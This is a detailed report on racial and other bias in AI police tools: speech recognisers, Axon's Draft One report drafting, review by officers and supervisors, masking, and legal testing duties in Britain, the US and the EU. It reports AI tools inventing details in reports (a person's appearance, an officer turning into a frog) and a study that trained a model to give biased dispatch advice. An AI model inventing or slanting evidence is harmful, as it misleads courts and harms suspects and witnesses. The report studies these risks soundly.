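Axon says it has turned off the model's "creativity" to keep drafts factual. This probably means it uses a very low temperature, which should make drafts more consistent and perhaps less inventive, but not fairer. As in the example of the nurses, a low temperature can turn a moderate bias in the training text into standard wording.

Officers' edits may also shape later drafts. Axon has described a feature that learns drafting rules from the changes a department's officers habitually make. The rules cover style and formatting rather than content, and Axon can review them. But a change in style can also change meaning. If officers in one department regularly changed "said" to "claimed" in reports of sexual assault, a rule based on that habit would introduce the same doubt into every colleague's drafts.

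### What speech recognisers mishear

Most speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, many of them from the web. OpenAI trained Whisper, one of the most widely used, on 680,000 hours of such material. Researchers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

If a man says "I never hit him" and the program transcribes it as "I hit him", it has left out one of four words, an error rate of 25%. The error rate counts a missing "never" the same as a missing "the".

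In the best-known comparison by race, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognisers and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026) point out in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. This suggests that the programs made errors mainly because of how the words sounded, and less because of vocabulary or grammar.

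Recognisers have since become much more accurate, but the gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine of them on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine made the most errors with Black speakers. Of the nine, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.5%, but its rate for white speakers was only 2.8%. The largest version of Whisper was more even, at 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance.

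At those rates, Qwen's recogniser would make about 25 mistakes in a 300-word account by a Black speaker and 8 in one by a white speaker. Whisper would make about 31 and 28. Qwen's would therefore be slightly more accurate for a Black witness, even though its gap between Black and white speakers is larger. But if a Black man and his white neighbour each gave an account of a fight, Qwen's transcript of the neighbour's account would have noticeably fewer mistakes, and a prosecutor might mistake that for a clearer memory.

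Five of the nine recognisers use a language model, pretrained on text, to turn processed sound into words. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's bias toward standard written English would widen the racial gap, but it didn't. One of the five had the smallest gap of all the accurate recognisers. Prejudice in web text therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of unequal transcription, and cleaning up that text would probably do little to fix the problem. However, people in this test read prepared sentences, so it couldn't show how a language model handles dialect grammar.

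Mojarad and Tang studied how grammar affects speech recognition, testing five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with African Americans. When a speaker left out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", the programs made more mistakes across the whole utterance. When a speaker dropped the final consonant of a word like "test", the mistakes were mostly limited to that word. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer mistakes overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature, so a police department can't assume that a more accurate recogniser will close the gap between speakers who use these features and those who don't.

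#### Accents, pauses and street noise

Foreign and regional accents cause similar problems. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it measured the gap between a standard American or southern British accent and the accent that the programs recognised worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. These figures overstate the typical gap because they use the worst accent in each set. Over the five years, the gap shrank significantly in only two sets, including the one with Irish speakers. Developers reported 61 evaluations of these recognisers on English, but only 12 took any account of accents.

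Some speech recognisers also add words that nobody said, and do so more often with some speakers than others. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's largest version added 495 words to its transcripts of 511 recordings of people with Indian accents. In one, it changed "grow sea monkeys" to "go and see what happens". It added words about a tenth as often with American accents.

Pauses can make unequal treatment worse. When the researchers inserted silence into recordings, the gap between accents in a small version of Whisper more than quadrupled. Body-camera recordings contain a lot of silence, since an officer may leave the camera running while walking to a door or waiting for someone to answer.

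In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four AI systems on 27 published body-camera recordings from UK police forces. Word error rates were fairly low, between 5.7% and 13.7%, but the systems missed between 28% and 48% of utterances or assigned them to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. Draft One was not among the systems tested, though Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that its transcripts can also mix up speakers. Mustafa and Husain chose not to label people's race or sex, so they could not test whether these mix-ups affect some groups more than others.

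Short answers, such as "No", "It wasn't me" or "I want a lawyer", seem particularly prone to transcription errors. *Decoding disparities* tested speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. The best recogniser had an error rate of 86% for utterances of under five words and 37% for those of more than eleven, mainly because it attributed words to the wrong speaker.

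#### How a misheard phrase changes a report

Suppose a woman tells an officer about her former boyfriend, "He be comin' round drunk." In African American English, "be" used this way marks something that happens regularly, so she means he keeps turning up drunk. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier research in which "be comin'" could be transcribed as "became". The transcript would then read "He became round drunk", which makes no sense, so anyone who read it would probably go back to the recording.

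Language models are good at tidying up clumsy sentences, so a draft might say "She stated that he became drunk" when the woman had reported a series of unwanted visits. The draft then describes only a man who once drank too much. Stalking and harassment charges usually depend on repeated behaviour, so if the police are considering one, the draft has lost the most important fact. The language model has also removed the odd phrasing that would have warned a reader of the mistake.

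Absurd mistakes are easier to notice. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), an AI-drafted report in Utah said that an officer had turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

A transcript can be correct word for word and still mislead. Stanley cites the case of a Louisiana suspect who told police, "give me a lawyer dog", using "dog" as a form of address. The state's highest court declined to hear his appeal, and one justice wrote that an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog" was not a request for a lawyer. People made that mistake without AI. A language model might have understood the suspect better than the justice did, or it might have left the remark out.

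### Axon's tests for racial bias

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reports two internal studies, each based on 382 sample reports. The first used counterfactual versions of the same transcript. Axon changed only the word for the suspect's race, so that he was Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or, as a control, of no stated race. It then scored the drafts on three measures:

- **Consistency:** whether the draft agreed with the transcript.
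- **Completeness:** whether it contained all the relevant facts.
- **Word choice severity:** how many incriminating words it used about the suspect, such as "fled" where it could have used "left".

Axon found no statistically significant difference between races on any of them. The design is sensible, and with 382 transcripts in five versions each, it would probably have detected a large effect from the word "Black".

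Axon's test was much less likely to expose a subtle bias than an obvious one. Axon published no scores or margins of error, so readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed, and it doesn't explain who or what did the scoring. A bigger weakness is that the test looked for bias by changing the word for race. The dialect experiments showed that a model can respond favourably when a prompt names a race and still judge people harshly for their dialect, so this is a poor way to find covert stereotypes.

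The second study could in principle have found them. Axon took transcripts that didn't mention race, looked up race in the form fields of the full report, and compared the drafts to see whether indirect cues, such as the location or the way people spoke, affected the result. Again it found no significant difference. But these drafts were about different incidents. If one group's sample contained more robberies and another's more traffic stops, that could hide a small bias or look like one. Axon doesn't give the number of reports for each race.

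Neither study covered sex, sexual orientation or disability. Both started from the transcript, so neither could detect facts that the speech recogniser had already lost. In 2024 Axon promised more detailed reports on the two studies. The 2025 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues doesn't mention them.

That paper does describe a separate study in which 24 experts rated reports without knowing whether the officer had used Draft One. Average scores for neutrality were almost identical, 4.13 out of 5 with the tool and 4.12 without it. This is mildly reassuring about the tool's general tone, but an average over all reports can't show whether those about Black suspects were less neutral than those about white suspects. Axon also found that reports written with the tool used fewer "very active" words, such as "run", and suggested that this might better protect the presumption of innocence. It might,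 but avoiding "run" would make a report less accurate if the suspect did run.

Draft One's main selling point is speed, but in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues found that officers with the tool wrote reports no faster than officers without it.

### What the ACLU and the EFF object to

Stanley opposes AI-drafted police reports altogether, partly because of inherited bias. He argues that language models pick up racism and sexism from the internet, that developers' safeguards don't fully remove them, and that a model could slant a report in ways an officer wouldn't notice. He offers no measurements of police reports and admits that nobody seems to know all the ways bias could get into one. His warning about the transcription of Black speakers has strong support. His warning about slanted drafting is plausible but still depends on evidence from other kinds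 of writing.

He also objects that Axon keeps its prompt secret. Kulkarni and colleagues say the prompt contains detailed instructions on quality and safety, but they don't publish it. A model's treatment of groups can depend heavily on the prompt, so outsiders who tested GPT-4 Turbo with their own prompt would learn only a little about Draft One.

He is also concerned about memory. People's recollections change when they learn new information about an event, so an officer who reads a draft before writing anything may start to remember the draft's version. If a stereotype from the training text leads the AI to write that a teenager "became aggressive", the officer may later sincerely testify to that as an eyewitness.

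The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is more worried about what officers say on camera. If an officer calls out "the suspect has a gun", the draft could state that the suspect was armed, that the officer saw a gun, or only that the officer said so. The first two present the officer's belief as fact. If officers are quicker to assume that a Black man is armed, a tool that wrote reports this way would strengthen their bias, even if the model itself were unbiased. The microphone's position adds to the problem because it may pick up an officer shouting "Stop resisting!" but miss the reply.

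In 2025 an EFF investigation found that when a report contained biased language, no record showed whether it came from the officer or the AI. Axon had chosen not to keep the original drafts. In response to new laws, it has since developed an option for American departments to keep them, but the setting is off by default. If a department turns it on, anyone with access can compare the AI's draft with the signed report. Axon already makes such comparisons to improve the product, according to its *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (2025).

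Stanley suggests that officers could save time more safely by recording a spoken account, having a program transcribe and lightly tidy it, and keeping the recording. Draft One can now work from an officer's narration alone, but the language model still writes the report, and the system doesn't keep the narration.

### Risks in witness statements

In England and Wales, much of the concern is about witness and victim statements. The Court of Appeal said in *Gibson* that officers should never use AI to prepare these statements in the way the officer in that case did. Calder and colleagues examine how language models could distort such statements and the documents that depend on them. Apart from one real mistake from the Hertfordshire trial, the problems below are risks they identified by reasoning about each task. They didn't measure how often these problems happen or whom they affect.

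Pronouns are the simplest example. A witness might say that "the doctor came out and told him to calm down", and the statement might refer to the doctor as "he". Calder and colleagues think that people reviewing the statement may not notice. The witness, who saw the doctor, has the best chance of noticing. If the doctor was a woman and nobody notices the error, the defence can use the discrepancy at trial to suggest that the witness is unreliable.

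Victim-blaming language could do more damage. A model might write that a woman "admitted" she had been drinking, or that she "failed to leave", when she had only described the evening. Calder and colleagues see two possible sources, the text used to train the model and the statements officers give it, though only the first would be inherited bias. According to notes in the study by Jorgensen and colleagues, language models also tend to intensify the sentiment of a text, so a faint tone of disbelief in an officer's report could become stronger in the summary.

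Other risks fall on people whose speech the tool handles poorly. It may misinterpret local slang for a person, a drug or a weapon. It may also misrepresent what is said by children, people with learning difficulties and people who speak English as a second language. When such a witness testifies, their words may not match the statement, and the lawyer cross-examining them can exploit the difference. These witnesses may also find it harder than others to explain why the statement is inaccurate.

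A model can also remove the emotion from people's statements. If it makes a frightened victim sound calm, a prosecutor may underestimate how serious the incident was. This could happen to any victim, but it would probably matter most where fear is an important part of the case, as in domestic abuse.

Police could also use language models to fill in risk assessment forms for domestic abuse. Calder and colleagues warn that the scores or emphasis might vary with an offender's protected characteristics, such as race or sex. Other officials may rely directly on the score, so any bias in it could affect their decisions.

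In Hertfordshire's trial of its statement-writing tool, ADA, the tool wrote "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her. When a model makes up a person's appearance, it can draw only on its training text and whatever the interview implies about them. The description could therefore reflect bias, though one example isn't evidence of it. Testers could check whether the appearances the tool invents for suspects tend to differ from those it invents for victims.

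### The study that is missing

According to Mustafa and Husain, researchers have so far evaluated police tools that work from body-camera audio mainly on adoption and time saved. The closest thing to an independent bias test is the dispatch experiment by Guey and colleagues, who have published their scenarios and code for others to use. Report drafting would be harder to test because the test would need to start with audio.

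Volunteers from different groups could describe the same staged incident in their own words to an officer wearing a body camera, both in a quiet room and on a busy street. Linguists would check that each account contained the same facts. *FairLENS* (2024), a project on speech recognition in law enforcement, used similar prompts, such as asking people to describe a car accident as if to an officer.

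The testers would then have the tool write two drafts from each recording, one from its own transcript and one from a transcript that a person had corrected. Suppose that, with its own transcripts, the tool omits a key fact from 9% of Black speakers' accounts and 4% of white speakers' accounts, a gap of five percentage points. With corrected transcripts, the figures are 4% and 3%. Roughly four of the five points would then come from transcription and one from the drafting, so the department would need a better recogniser more urgently than a better prompt. (These figures are invented.)

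To find out which cues affect the language model's drafts, the testers would change one at a time in the corrected transcripts. They could change a name, a pronoun or the dialect, or replace a suspect's girlfriend with a boyfriend. They would also change the race and sex entered on the form, which Axon's counterfactual study didn't do. To measure how much the drafts vary anyway, they would rerun some transcripts unchanged and also reword some without changing their meaning. Detecting a gap of two points could take more than a thousand pairs.

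People who didn't know which version they were reading would score the drafts against a list of facts drawn up in advance, including facts that help the suspect, such as a claim of self-defence. They would also check whether each remark was attributed to the right speaker and whether the draft introduced it with "said", "claimed" or "admitted". Axon's count of incriminating words might miss the difference if the white man "said" he was at home and the Black man "claimed" he was.

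Working officers could then edit the same drafts, since a bias that officers reliably remove would do little harm. Stored drafts from real cases could add to this evidence, although real suspects differ in more than one detail. An outside researcher would need a police department willing to give access to the tool, and probably Axon's help to feed it corrected transcripts.

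## Whether officer review, masking and legal duties catch the bias

Police text tools usually leave the last step to a person, such as an officer who edits the draft, a supervisor who approves the report or a dispatcher who can overrule the suggested priority. The fifth claim is that inherited bias gets past these people and affects decisions. Nobody seems to have traced biased wording from a model's draft through an officer's edits to a charge, so the evidence is indirect. In experiments, people often follow biased AI advice, and officers miss many errors when they check drafts. Masking a name or race removes that cue but leaves others. British equality law probably already requires forces to test text tools for bias, while the newer American rules require only disclosure, record-keeping and review.

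### What a reviewer can see

Suppose a man tells an officer that he hit someone in self-defence. The AI's draft describes him as holding a knife when he was holding a phone, omits his claim of self-defence, and calls him "agitated" where "upset" would have fitted the recording just as well.

The error about the knife is the easiest to catch, because the officer can compare the sentence with the footage. Omissions from summaries, such as the missing claim of self-defence, are harder to notice. Checking "agitated" against the recording won't help, because the word fits and the officer never sees the draft about another man, in which the tool might have written "upset".

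Experience reviewing drafts doesn't ensure that an officer will notice bias. Suppose the tool uses "agitated" in 12% of drafts about Black suspects and 8% of comparable drafts about white suspects. An officer who reviews 50 of each will see the word in about six drafts about Black suspects and four about white suspects. Differences that small often arise by chance, so even an attentive officer would have no reason to suspect the tool.

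Calder and colleagues note that spotting an omission or invention in a witness statement depends partly on the memory of the interviewer and the witness. They add that people leave things out without AI too, and that using a tool may make staff more alert to the problem.

Review can also create a racial gap where the model had none. Suppose a model adds "aggressive" to 10% of drafts, whatever the suspect's race. If officers delete the word 60% of the time for white suspects but 40% for Black suspects, it will remain in 4% of signed reports about white suspects and 6% of those about Black suspects.

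### How people respond to biased advice

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to police work. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

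Some participants also received advice from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The training took only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

The table shows odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means that the man's race or religion made no difference.

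| Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black, against white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim, against no religion mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: Black, against white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim, against no religion mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of Black men. Only the four ratios for biased recommendations were statistically significant, and clinical training gave little protection against the bias.

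There is decent evidence for the flags, which look like an easy remedy. A recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a flag from the same biased model had no clear effect. But each group had only about 80 to 115 people, and for clinicians judging Black men, the data do not rule out a flag effect as large as the recommendation's.

It's also doubtful that the result carries over to police summaries. A summary is like a flag in that it describes rather than recommends, but the participants who ignored the flags could read the whole account of the call. An officer who reads a slanted summary may have nothing else to go on, and no label marks the slanted part as the model's opinion.

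In hiring, people follow biased advice even more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that favoured neither group, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They also followed recommendations that went against common stereotypes, so existing prejudice doesn't fully explain their choices. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes influenced by them.

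The researchers gave the candidates equally good work histories, so following a suggestion didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. The 90% figure therefore probably overstates how often someone would accept bad advice about a case with clear evidence, and is a better guide to close calls. Taking a test of their own unconscious associations beforehand helped a little, making people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

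A biased AI tool can affect people's judgment even after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. They made the same kind of errors when they later did the task alone. An officer who reads a year's worth of AI drafts might likewise pick up their vocabulary.

Some evidence also favours human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched for themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and spending more effort on the choice made the lists fairer still. This suggests giving people time to form their own view, which is hard to do with a tool meant to save time.

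Warning people about a specific bias may also work. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with AI, and with AI plus a visual explanation of its bias. The explanations made decisions fairer. But someone has to measure a tool's bias before anyone can explain it to officers, and nobody has published a detailed enough measurement for police drafting tools.

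### Officers and supervisors checking reports

Two studies have looked at how police staff check reports, but neither compared reports about different groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked the officers to correct them. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him.

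In real use, the officer would have been at the scene and might well remember that there was no knife. The officers in the test also had no training in editing AI-written text. The memo acknowledges that the right training might produce better results, and it gives no error rates. Still, if officers can miss an invented knife, they are unlikely to catch subtler bias such as a slightly loaded adjective.

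Supervisors are the next check. Adams and colleagues asked 92 supervisors, who had an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports, to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. Twenty came from Draft One, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying these. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate of about 22%.

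The supervisors would have sent back nearly four in five reports, so they weren't lenient. But their criticisms of the AI-assisted reports didn't affect whether they approved them. Those criticisms included lower ratings for completeness, which makes sense because the tool works only from a transcript.

The accuracy result is fairly weak. The study compared six aspects of quality, and the difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.038) would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on average on all six, but the scores aren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. All six differences would therefore point the same way by chance more often than the roughly 3% of the time expected if they were independent.

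Some omissions affect one group so plainly that a careful reader notices. The US Justice Department's COPS Office describes an AI-written report for an Oklahoma officer that included the words of an English-speaking victim but nothing from a person who spoke no English. A police captain recognised this as a problem with the tool. The omission would have been much harder to notice if the draft had kept half of what the second person said.

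Requiring human review doesn't guarantee that it happens. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom facial recognition software had linked to a bank fraud in North Dakota. The software's maker said that police had to corroborate matches independently. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. That error was far easier to check than a difference in wording caused by a language tool's bias.

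### Planted errors and missing drafts

Draft One can insert deliberate errors into a draft to test whether officers read it before signing. Axon lets each department's administrators configure the tool's safeguards. A department could use the results to find officers who need more training. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that Axon's planted errors are unlike the ones AI tends to make, which may limit their usefulness. An officer can catch an absurd sentence just by reading the draft, without comparing it with what happened.

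Planted errors could test for bias if they were subtler. A department could change "said" to "claimed" in a random sample of drafts, record how often officers changed it back, and compare the rates for Black and white suspects. The department would have to correct any planted errors that officers missed before the report went further. This would measure how much officers contribute to the problem, which testing the model alone can't do.

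Safeguards can also fail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that Axon had told one Colorado police department about a bug that let officers bypass them at least three times.

No one can tell what officers change without the first draft. An Axon product manager said the company originally stored no drafts because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the draft to an officer's unfinished work in a word processor, which nobody has to save. The EFF replies that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a draft in a word processor. This matters for bias because a slanted word could come from either the officer or the software.

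Some departments couldn't identify which reports the tool had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could list them because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for that text. It found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months.

In England and Wales, the disclosure rules are a reason to keep drafts. Calder and colleagues explain that if an AI tool invents evidence in a witness statement and an officer corrects it, police should still list the faulty version as material the prosecution doesn't plan to use. The defence could then use it to question the witness's reliability. During Hertfordshire's trial of ADA, staff had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, which added to their workload. There is still no agreement on how to treat other intermediate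 material, such as prompts.

Axon's analysis of officers' edits could help to show whether officers correct drafts about one racial group less often. Axon (2025) keeps the results indefinitely, after a language model has removed personal data. If the model also removes the suspect's race, nobody could use the results for this check.

### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest technical remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not let race or sex affect your answer", which can work well in simple tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 make yes-or-no decisions about invented people, such as whether to approve a loan. Telling the model in the prompt that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced the differences between groups.

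*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that anti-bias instructions stopped working reliably in hiring tasks once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Police case files contain far more incidental detail than job adverts, so anti-bias instructions may be unreliable there too.

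Karvonen and Marks had more success altering the model's internal numbers to weaken its representation of race and gender, which kept the differences below 2.5%. The developer of a commercial model could do this, but a police force that uses the model over the internet can't.

In the dispatch experiment, the prompts told the models to judge only by the incident and any danger, but several models still changed their answers about unclear calls. The researchers didn't run the same calls without this instruction, so it may have reduced the problem without removing it.

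The instruction "be fair" is also hard to apply to a summary because it doesn't specify what the summary should contain. An instruction to include every injury, weapon, threat and claim of self-defence might do more to prevent uneven omissions, but this needs testing with the actual tool.

### Choosing a model that tests better

A force could instead choose a model that has done well in tests. In the care-notes study, Llama 3 treated men and women alike, while Gemma did not. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that error rates varied between AI products, although they measured accuracy rather than bias.

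The researchers also found that error rates varied between types of report, which makes choosing a model harder. Llama 3's greater bias on Wikipedia content suggests that a good result applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of document tested.

A bias test result can go out of date without the force knowing, because suppliers replace models, sometimes several times a year, and a newer model may write better but be less even-handed. A contract could require the supplier to announce every change and let the force rerun a fixed set of counterfactual pairs before it takes effect. This is probably the most practical of the technical remedies, because the force can detect bias this way without understanding its cause.

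### Masking names and race

Masking means removing demographic cues before the model processes the text. A program could replace "Jamal Washington" with "Person A", delete the word "Black" and restore both afterwards. If a counterfactual pair differs only in those details, masking makes the two versions identical. This guarantees, more firmly than any other remedy does, that the paired gap for those cues is zero, apart from random variation.

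Masking is guaranteed to hide only the cues that the program removes. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI tools for screening résumés, cites Drage and Mackereth's argument that vendors who claim to remove race and gender from their tools misunderstand the problem.

#### Race-blind charging in California

California uses masking for prosecutors rather than for language models. Since January 2025, a 2022 law, AB 2778, has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a redacted file. Staff or software remove direct references to race and details that could reveal it. A prosecutor then reviews the complete file and must record any change from the first decision and the reason for it.

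*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2021) reports a test of an automatic redaction program in an American prosecutor's office. Readers had difficulty guessing a suspect's race from the redacted reports. Charging rates hardly changed, which the researchers had expected because they had already found little sign of racial bias in the office's decisions. The study therefore shows that masking is feasible, but not that it makes decisions fairer.

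The California procedure also has gaps where the risk of bias from text tools may be greatest. It covers race but not sex or sexual orientation, and the law excludes several kinds of case, including domestic violence, sexual offences and hate crimes. In those cases, prosecutors often have to take into account who the people involved are.

#### Proxies

A proxy is a detail that hints at someone's group without naming it. Police files are full of them. A street, school, mosque, hairstyle or history of stop-and-search can suggest a person's race or religion. "My boyfriend" reveals the speaker's sexuality if the reader knows the speaker is a man.

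Dialect is the hardest proxy to remove. If a witness says "He be comin' round drunk", replacing her name leaves her dialect in place. A program could rewrite the sentence in standard English, but the rewrite might lose the information that the visits were regular, and a court may need her exact words. The program would probably also be a language model, which would bring the same bias in at an earlier stage.

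Other cues, such as the victim's sexuality in a report of a homophobic assault, have to stay because the task depends on them. Removing references to sex from a file about five people would make it hard to tell who each "they" refers to.

Masking therefore suits narrow tasks, such as ranking routine reports by urgency, better than drafting. A force that masks a tool's input should still keep the demographic data separately, because otherwise it can't check whether the proxies are having an effect.

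### The duty to test

The strongest legal argument for testing text tools in Britain comes from a case about live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a local campaigner supported by Liberty, challenged South Wales Police's use of the technology in Cardiff. In August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* [2020] EWCA Civ 1058, the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because it had breached the public sector equality duty.

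Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality when they carry out their functions. The duty covers race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, disability and age, among other characteristics.

There was no clear evidence that the South Wales software was biased, but the court held that the force still had a duty to take reasonable steps to find out. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but a police force can't pass its own duty to a supplier. The force also argued that officers checked every match before acting. The court held that this wasn't enough to meet the duty, and noted that people make mistakes too.

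This reasoning also applies to text tools, because section 149 covers what a public body does, whatever technology it uses. A force that adopts a summarising tool usually has no evidence of bias because nobody has looked for it. The developer seldom reveals the tool's training text, and the force's main safeguard is an officer who reviews the output.

A force could try to argue that its language tools differ from the technology in *Bridges*, which scanned large numbers of people in public and which the court called novel and controversial. How much a public body must do depends on what is at stake, so correcting the grammar of an internal email needs much less testing than summarising evidence. Bias in a summary is also harder to measure than a false match. But counterfactual pairs are a reasonable and fairly cheap way to look for it, and a force that had done nothing would be in a weak position.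 This is an inference from *Bridges*, which did not consider language models.

The duty concerns the process, so a force that tested properly, found a small gap and had a good reason to continue might comply. Someone who suffered discrimination would need to use a different part of the Act. Its rules on indirect discrimination can make a practice unlawful even if it applies to everyone, when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the police can't justify it. Dialect isn't a protected characteristic, but these rules could cover a tool that misrepresented speakers of a dialect used mostly by Black people.

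Some forces' policies come close to what *Bridges* requires. Under Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), staff must assess the effect on equality before they buy or develop an AI tool, test outputs for different groups and make sure people can challenge the results. For a tool from an outside supplier, the forces must "seek clarification from the provider" that such testing has taken place. If the provider says yes but gives no figures, the forces will be in much the same position as South Wales Police was in *Bridges*.

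### The rules in December 2026

Most of the specific rules on police AI deal with accuracy or openness rather than unequal treatment.

| Rule or body | Does it require a test for differences between groups? | What else does it involve? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010, as applied in *Bridges* | In effect yes, but it sets no method or limit | No specific rule on AI disclosure or review |
| Pause on AI in court statements, England and Wales | No | Forces had to stop using the tools |
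| PoliceAI | The government has promised tests, but not by law | National development, pilots and expansion |
| California's SB 524 | No | A label, officer review, an audit trail and the first draft |
| Utah's law on AI-written reports | No | A disclosure and officer review |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Partly, through checks for bias in data | Human oversight and impact assessments |

IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that forces had to pause their use of AI for court statements and some other criminal justice tasks in June 2026. The stated reason was that invented or inaccurate content could compromise court cases. Several forces had started using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them. A more accurate tool could meet that concern about court cases and still leave out more facts about one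 group than another.

The government launched PoliceAI in the same month. CMS's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) traces it to a January White Paper on policing, in which the government promised consistent and ethical use of AI across forces. National testing would make sense, because the 43 forces in England and Wales would otherwise have to repeat the same work. But unless the results become public, outsiders won't know whether the tests covered dialect or only names.

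Jorgensen and colleagues note that the British police chiefs' AI Playbook advises forces to identify which groups a tool could affect differently and to check for racial disparities. The Playbook gives little detail on how to do this, and forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations. The government also has a standard for publishing information about algorithmic tools, but police don't have to follow it, and forces had published only two records by 2025.

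Elworthy (2026) reports in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that independent experts will examine how police use AI in the county. Such a panel could ask for counterfactual tests, but that alone would not give it the power to stop a tool.

Utah was the first US state to require police to disclose AI's role in their reports. California followed when its governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to The Good Men Project. The law took effect in January 2026. Officers must sign to confirm that they have reviewed an AI-assisted report, and departments must keep the first draft for as long as the final report. SB 524 doesn't require anyone to compare those drafts by race or sex, but it preserves them for anyone who wants to, which may be more useful for research on bias than the disclosure.

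Some prosecutors have gone further on their own. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept reports written with AI. Its reason was also accuracy, because an otherwise excellent report had mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

The EU AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring a bias test. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, judge the reliability of evidence or assess a person's risk of reoffending. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The list doesn't include report drafting, so developers of tools that only produce drafts may not have this duty. Jorgensen and colleagues report that critics consider the Act's exceptions for law enforcement very broad.

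The EU AI Act's bans, including one on predicting whether a person will commit a crime purely from profiling, have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The Act doesn't govern British police.

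### Safeguards or binding limits

The police case for continuing to use these tools starts with the time they could save. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports that the national centre could free the equivalent of 3,000 officers for frontline work. In an American survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Delays also harm victims, including those from groups that biased tools might disadvantage.

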